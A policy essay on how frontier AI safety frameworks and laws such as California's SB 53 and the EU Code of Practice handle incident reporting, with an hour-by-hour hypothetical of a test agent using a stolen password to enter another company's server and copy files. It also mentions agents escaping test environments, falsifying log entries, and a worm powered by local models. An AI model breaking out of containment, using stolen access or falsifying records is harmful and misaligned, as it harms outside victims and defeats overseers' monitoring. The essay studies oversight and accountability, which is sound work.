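A safety framework can work well inside a company and still be of little use to anyone else. Suppose a developer promises to tell its leadership and the "relevant authorities" about serious incidents. Its staff know which managers to tell, but a regulator can't tell whether it is one of the relevant authorities, and a company whose servers an AI agent has entered can't tell whether it will be notified.

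Most frameworks have this gap because companies wrote them as plans for themselves. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) calls them self-authored and self-enforced, and notes that there is no mechanism for verifying them. California's SB 53 has only partly changed this. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the law requires large developers to describe their governance structures and cybersecurity measures, but lets them redact proprietary or security-sensitive details. A developer could meet these requirements without saying who outside the company may object to a test or stop one.

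Several American states have nevertheless based their AI laws on these documents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, reflected in laws in California, New York and Illinois and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If laws are going to rely this heavily on frameworks, enforcers need to be able to use them.

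### Proposals for connecting developers with outsiders

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, compared five American proposals from 2023 and 2024. For each one, *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) examines who would do most of the oversight and which tasks would go to others.

| Proposal | Main overseer | Tasks for others |
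|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's approach to frontier risk, 2023 | The developer | Outside testers look for weaknesses; a board shared with Microsoft helps decide on deployment |
| Zero Trust AI Governance, by three civil society groups, 2023 | Federal government | Auditors with full access to data monitor released systems |
| Frontier AI Regulation, by 24 scholars, 2023 | Government | Developers, researchers and consumer representatives help write standards; auditors test models |
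| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | State government | Auditors check compliance; computing companies check their customers |
| Framework by four US senators, 2024 | A federal oversight body | Computing companies report large purchases or use of computing power |

All five proposals depend on safety frameworks or standards and on developers disclosing information about their work, although OpenAI's, the only one that gives industry the main role, does not specifically mention disclosure to the government. The proposals differ much more on what outsiders may do with that information. For example, the scholars and the senators would have the government license some models, while SB 1047 would have relied on lawsuits by the attorney general.

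Four of the five proposals also assume that capable auditors already exist and can get access to the systems they need to check. Narayanan and colleagues doubt this, citing research on auditors who lack independence and on poorly defined audit standards. They add that several policies could overburden the same few auditors. They left timing out of their comparison because the proposals rarely specify the order of steps. This is a serious omission for anyone who has to decide whom to contact first after an agent escapes.

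Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that frontier AI needs an agreed standard for what counts as safe enough, reasons for developers to meet it, and evidence that they do. He would prefer federal fines for breaking a specific set of standards, along with rewards for reporting mistakes honestly. Insurers, investors and government purchasers could ask developers to meet the same standards, so that oversight would not collapse if companies captured one of these institutions.

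Brundage's evidence would come from publication, outside assessment and whistleblowers. Protecting whistleblowers is useful even when nobody comes forward, because if staff can safely report a flagrant violation, the absence of reports is some evidence that there hasn't been one. Brundage does not say which institution should receive each kind of evidence or who should act on it, and acknowledges that the three ingredients are not a complete prescription.

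Gillian Hadfield, who also proposed regulatory markets, would start with a national register of the most advanced AI models. She, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly first suggested it in 2023, and *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes how it would work. Before deploying one of these models in a country, a developer would confidentially tell the government how much computing power and data it had used, where the data came from, which tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The model would not have to pass any test. The government would learn which models exist, and its staff would gain the expertise to decide what rules, if any, to write.

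Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before buying access, much as employers check that a new employee is allowed to work. If one developer disclosed a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, officials could suspend the registration of any model with that ability, and customers would have to stop using those models. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". But the off-switch works through customers, so it would not stop a developer from running its own unreleased model.

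Hadfield also proposes registering AI agents, as states register companies, so that someone who wanted to sue over an agent's actions could find out who was responsible. A supplier could refuse to sign a contract with an unregistered agent. Registration would help less against an agent that breaks into a server with a stolen password, since that agent does not need to identify itself.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is about making an existing California law, SB 53, work. The law relies on developers to design their own precautions and disclose evidence about them, and on public bodies to check what they disclose. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state used to design its approach. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks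 must be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also think the state needs more people who can evaluate models, and fuller information about serious incidents.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is more sceptical about how compliance is checked. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic verification, which leaves the attorney general to rely on news reports, tips and suspicion. The Carnegie report also recommends that California build a stronger verification system, so the two disagree less than they seem to, but ARI's description is currently closer to how the law operates.

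ARI (2026) would also require confidential quarterly reports to the federal government on how far developers have automated AI research, and a report of any material change within four business days. This would be useful because the government would learn of a dangerous trend before an accident occurred.

Most of the proposals would have developers tell outsiders more, but they differ on whether the public should see that information. The civil society groups want published audits, while Hadfield wants a confidential register. The two could easily coexist, since a government may need the details of a hacking test, while the public may need to know only that someone independent ran one.

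Two other papers focus more on the lack of an institution to act on the information. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) argues that the United States has neither an agreed process for acting on frontier risks nor an institution built to do it. *AI Needs an Accountability Architecture* (Karoum, 2026) also argues that AI is outpacing the institutions meant to govern it, and offers a seven-step plan.

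### An intrusion, hour by hour

Suppose a large Californian developer is testing an unreleased model above SB 53's size threshold. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, monitoring software alerts staff that an agent has used a stolen password to enter another company's server and copy some customer files. Nobody is injured, and the agent has not tried to deceive the developer. The table shows what the developer would have to report in this case and in more serious ones.

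| Time since the developer found out | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Tell a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | – |
| 2 days | – | First report, if critical infrastructure has suffered serious and irreversible disruption |
| 5 days | – | First report on a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 10 days | – | First report, if somebody has died |
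| 15 days | Report any "critical safety incident" | First report on serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
| Later | Regular summaries of risks from internal use | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

In the first hour, only the developer knows about the intrusion and only its staff can stop the agent. Neither SB 53 nor the Code gives them a deadline for pausing the test. A judge could order a pause, but only after someone learned of the intrusion and asked for one.

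The staff would also need to save the evidence. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois require reports of certain incidents but do not say what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Companies generally have to preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but that duty may not be clear to an engineer trying to restore a shared system.

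By noon the staff know whose server the agent entered. The reporting rules in SB 53 and the Code direct them to public authorities but not to the victim. A responsible developer would also call the victim so that it could change its passwords. If the stolen files contain Europeans' personal data, the victim generally has 72 hours from learning of the theft to notify a data-protection authority. A developer that delays its call therefore also delays the warning to the people whose data the agent took.

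California's 24-hour deadline, which would fall on Tuesday morning, does not apply here. It would apply if the server controlled hospital equipment and patients were in immediate danger. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, the developer would then have to notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours rather than 15 days.

If the breach counts as serious, the developer has to tell the EU's AI Office what happened by Saturday, the Code's five-day deadline. The European Commission could then demand documents and might ask to examine the model, although the developer could reply that the AI Act's exemption for testing applies. The Commission could not order a withdrawal, because the model is not on the market.

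The developer would probably not have to file a report under California's 15-day deadline, since nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive its developer. If the agent had caused a death, the developer would have to report it, but too late to protect the person who died. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), officials may share such a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, and it is exempt from public-records requests. The list does not include the victim or other developers whose test environments might have the same weakness.

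California's attorney general could investigate and sue, the victim could sue, and police could investigate the intrusion as a possible crime. None of these authorities is responsible for comparing what the developer told California with what it told the EU, or for checking within the first few hours that the agent had really stopped.

New York's 72-hour deadline takes effect in January 2027, but shorter deadlines alone would have done little in the Hugging Face case. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, the Code's deadline would have been 25 July and California's 4 August. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July came before both deadlines, but the attack had started ten days before the company made the connection. A reporting requirement that covered the warning signs in May would have been much more useful.

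A reporting deadline also helps only if a company looks for incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that other developers identified or disclosed similar incidents only after OpenAI's announcement. Any deadline therefore has to come with rules about monitoring.

### What a usable framework would contain

The gaps in this example suggest seven provisions. The wording and deadlines below are illustrative.

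| Provision | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Named recipients | We will call the affected company, then notify the EU's AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services. |
| Trigger and deadlines | If an agent reaches any system outside its test, we will call within four hours and report within three days, even if it did no harm. |
| Preserved records | We will copy the logs, model version and test settings to storage that agents and the test team cannot alter, and keep them for five years. |
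| Access for evaluators | An evaluator named in this framework may examine the records and question staff within two days. |
| Safety case | Before a high-risk test, we will explain in plain language why it is safe and name a person responsible for each assumption. |
| Route for objections | Staff, evaluators and affected outsiders may challenge an assumption. A board member will reply within ten days and copy the reply to the regulator. |
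| Conflicting instructions | Where we may lawfully choose, we will keep the model paused for up to 14 days while the authorities settle their disagreement. |

Different recipients need different information, so sending everybody the same report would either reveal too much to some or leave out what others need. The victim needs to know which accounts the agent used and which files it copied, but it doesn't need the model's weights. Other developers need a description of the weakness that let the agent out. A regulator needs enough information to judge whether the developer's explanation is true.

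A developer should send the first notice before it fully understands the incident. If the deadline for a complete explanation is too short, staff will guess at the cause or write something vague. A short call followed by a fuller report avoids this, and the Code's updates already work roughly this way. Minor escapes could go into a monthly list, as long as the developer also explains how it decided they were minor.

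Besides the agent's own account of what it did, investigators would want network logs, the exact model version, the test's settings, any alerts, and a note of who saw them. Automatically copying records outside the test environment would have saved the message board that OpenAI accidentally wiped in July, and would help investigators notice when an agent had falsified an entry.

If developers and evaluators agree on access before an incident, they don't have to negotiate while evidence is disappearing. The agreement should settle who pays, what the evaluator may publish and who decides disputes about redactions. It should also name a substitute evaluator, because if five companies rely on the same small one, a weakness that affects all of them could leave four waiting while it works with the fifth.

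#### A safety case that a judge can follow

For the test in the example, the developer might claim that no agent can reach an outside system for long enough to do serious harm. It could argue that the test environment has no route to the internet, that monitoring software will detect it if an agent finds one, and that staff will stop the agent within 30 minutes. The evidence would include a network inspection, a trial of the software and a timed drill.

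After an intrusion, a judge or regulator could ask which part of the argument had failed: whether anybody had inspected the network after the last change, whether the monitoring software was running, and who received the alert. A non-specialist could pursue these questions much more easily than the question of whether the company's AI development was safe in general. The same document would also show an evaluator what to check before the test.

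*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises current AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. In other dangerous industries, engineers begin a safety case early in development and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer should explain why a model is safe to train and test internally, as well as why it is safe to sell.

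Feakins and colleagues also warn about "paper safety", which means writing a safety case to confirm a decision already made. Naming somebody responsible for each assumption helps a little, but an outsider still needs to check some of the assumptions. A regulator could choose a few at random and ask to see the evidence for them the same day. Brundage would place each system's safety case inside a larger one for the whole organisation, covering matters such as outside assessment and whistleblower protection. That would make it easier to notice when every system depended on the same overworked monitoring team.

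#### Objections and disagreements

Outsiders also need a way to challenge a safety case before something goes wrong. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* argues for an independent public-interest layer between corporate self-regulation and state enforcement. A public-interest group could serve as that layer in the objections process. It would receive the non-sensitive parts of safety cases, and an evaluator with security clearance could examine the rest on its behalf.

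A developer would not have time to answer every complaint about AI in detail, so it could limit full replies to objections that identify a particular assumption and give a reason to doubt it. For example, it would reply in full to someone who asked whether anyone had turned on the monitoring for a hacking test, but not to a general demand to stop building AI. An objection would mainly create a dated record that the company knew about the problem, which a regulator could act on and a court could use later. It would not automatically stop a test.

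Authorities will sometimes disagree. Police might want a compromised machine left running so that they can trace what the agent did, while the victim's regulator wants it off. Or a federal agency might clear a model that the European Commission still considers dangerous. Staying paused for a few days is usually safer than restarting a test and risking an intrusion that the company can't undo. The pause needs an end date, or any authority could block a project indefinitely just by disagreeing.

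A company's framework cannot settle such disputes alone, because it can only commit the company to a course of action where the law leaves a choice. It can't overrule a court order or give a foreign regulator new powers. Legislators would have to name a lead authority for each type of decision. For an intrusion, a cybersecurity agency might direct the first response, and the AI regulator might then decide when testing could resume.

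These provisions would be better in a common standard than in separate policies written by each company. A precise promise, such as calling victims within four hours, carries legal risk, but that risk doesn't put any developer at a disadvantage if all of them have to make the same promise.

### Paperwork, candour and early rules

More recipients would mean more reports. Suppose a developer has 80 escapes in a year, must notify four authorities of each, and spends three hours on each notice. That would take 960 hours (80 × 4 × 3), or about half of one employee's working year. If all four authorities accepted the same form, it would take 240 hours. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford either, although full investigations would take much longer than first notices.

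The authorities may have more trouble than the developers. If several companies each report dozens of escapes, a small office could miss the important one, so the Carnegie report's question about how California sorts incidents is an important one. Developers could state at the top of a common form whether the agent is still active, whether it reached an outside system and whether other developers have the same weakness. Officials could read those answers in a minute. SB 53 also lets California accept a federal report in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict, which would avoid some duplication.

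A harder problem is that honesty may lead to lawsuits. California and Florida have both used OpenAI's own statements against it. SB 53 reports are exempt from public-records requests, but that does not stop the attorney general from suing over what they reveal. SB 53's ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This exception helps a company that makes an honest mistake, but not one whose honest report reveals its negligence.

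Suppose an incident would cost a developer $3 million in lawsuits if it became known, and the penalty for failing to report it is $1 million. Reporting would cost $3 million, while staying silent would cost $4 million if somebody found out and nothing otherwise. A developer that cared only about money would therefore report only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 75% (3 ÷ 4).

Now suppose the law limits how others can use the report, which reduces the cost of reporting to $1 million. A developer that stays silent gets no such protection, so reporting now makes financial sense whenever the chance of discovery is above 25% (1 ÷ 4). Without that protection, raising the penalty for silence to $9 million would produce the same threshold (3 ÷ 12). These figures are invented, but they show that legislators can encourage reporting by making it cheaper, making silence more expensive,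 or both.

Direct evidence about AI developers is scarce, but other fields offer indirect evidence. In American aviation, pilots can report unintentional mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though not for a crime or an accident. NASA removes the names before sharing what it has learned. Anonymity would be harder to protect in frontier AI, which has so few developers that the details of an incident might identify the company.

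Disclosing mistakes does not always lead to more lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from about 2.1 to 0.75. The study had no comparison group, and claims may have been falling elsewhere in Michigan too. Hospitals also deal with individual patients, who may want an explanation more than a trial, while an AI developer may face an attorney general. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that disclosure must be legally disastrous.

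The best compromise is to protect the report but not the facts in it. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure does this by keeping the required reports, and documents that a company creates only to prepare them, out of court while leaving other evidence available. Under a similar rule for AI, a victim could not use the developer's incident report in a lawsuit but could still obtain the logs and question the staff. The developer should lose this protection if it lied, reported late without good reason or destroyed records. Otherwise it could use a report to escape responsibility.

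The remaining objection is that rules written now could preserve bad practices. Nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model, and a standard that required today's tests might discourage developers from inventing better ones. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for relying on disclosure and incident reports instead of rigid technical requirements, which leaves room for experiments. Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety cases into fixed rules, because a safety case is supposed to change with the system.

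This is a good argument against specifying tests in detail, but a much weaker one against the seven provisions. A developer can change its containment methods every week and still keep its logs, call a victim and answer an evaluator's questions. Legislators could require a review of the triggers every year and after any major incident, and let the regulator update them without a new law.

Rules about who can report AI incidents may go out of date. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models, running on local machines, to power a computer worm that adapted as it spread. Frontier developers might not know about such an attack, so a system that accepted reports only from them could miss it. The reporting channel should therefore also accept reports from victims, security researchers and companies that run downloaded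 models, even if only the largest developers are required to use it.
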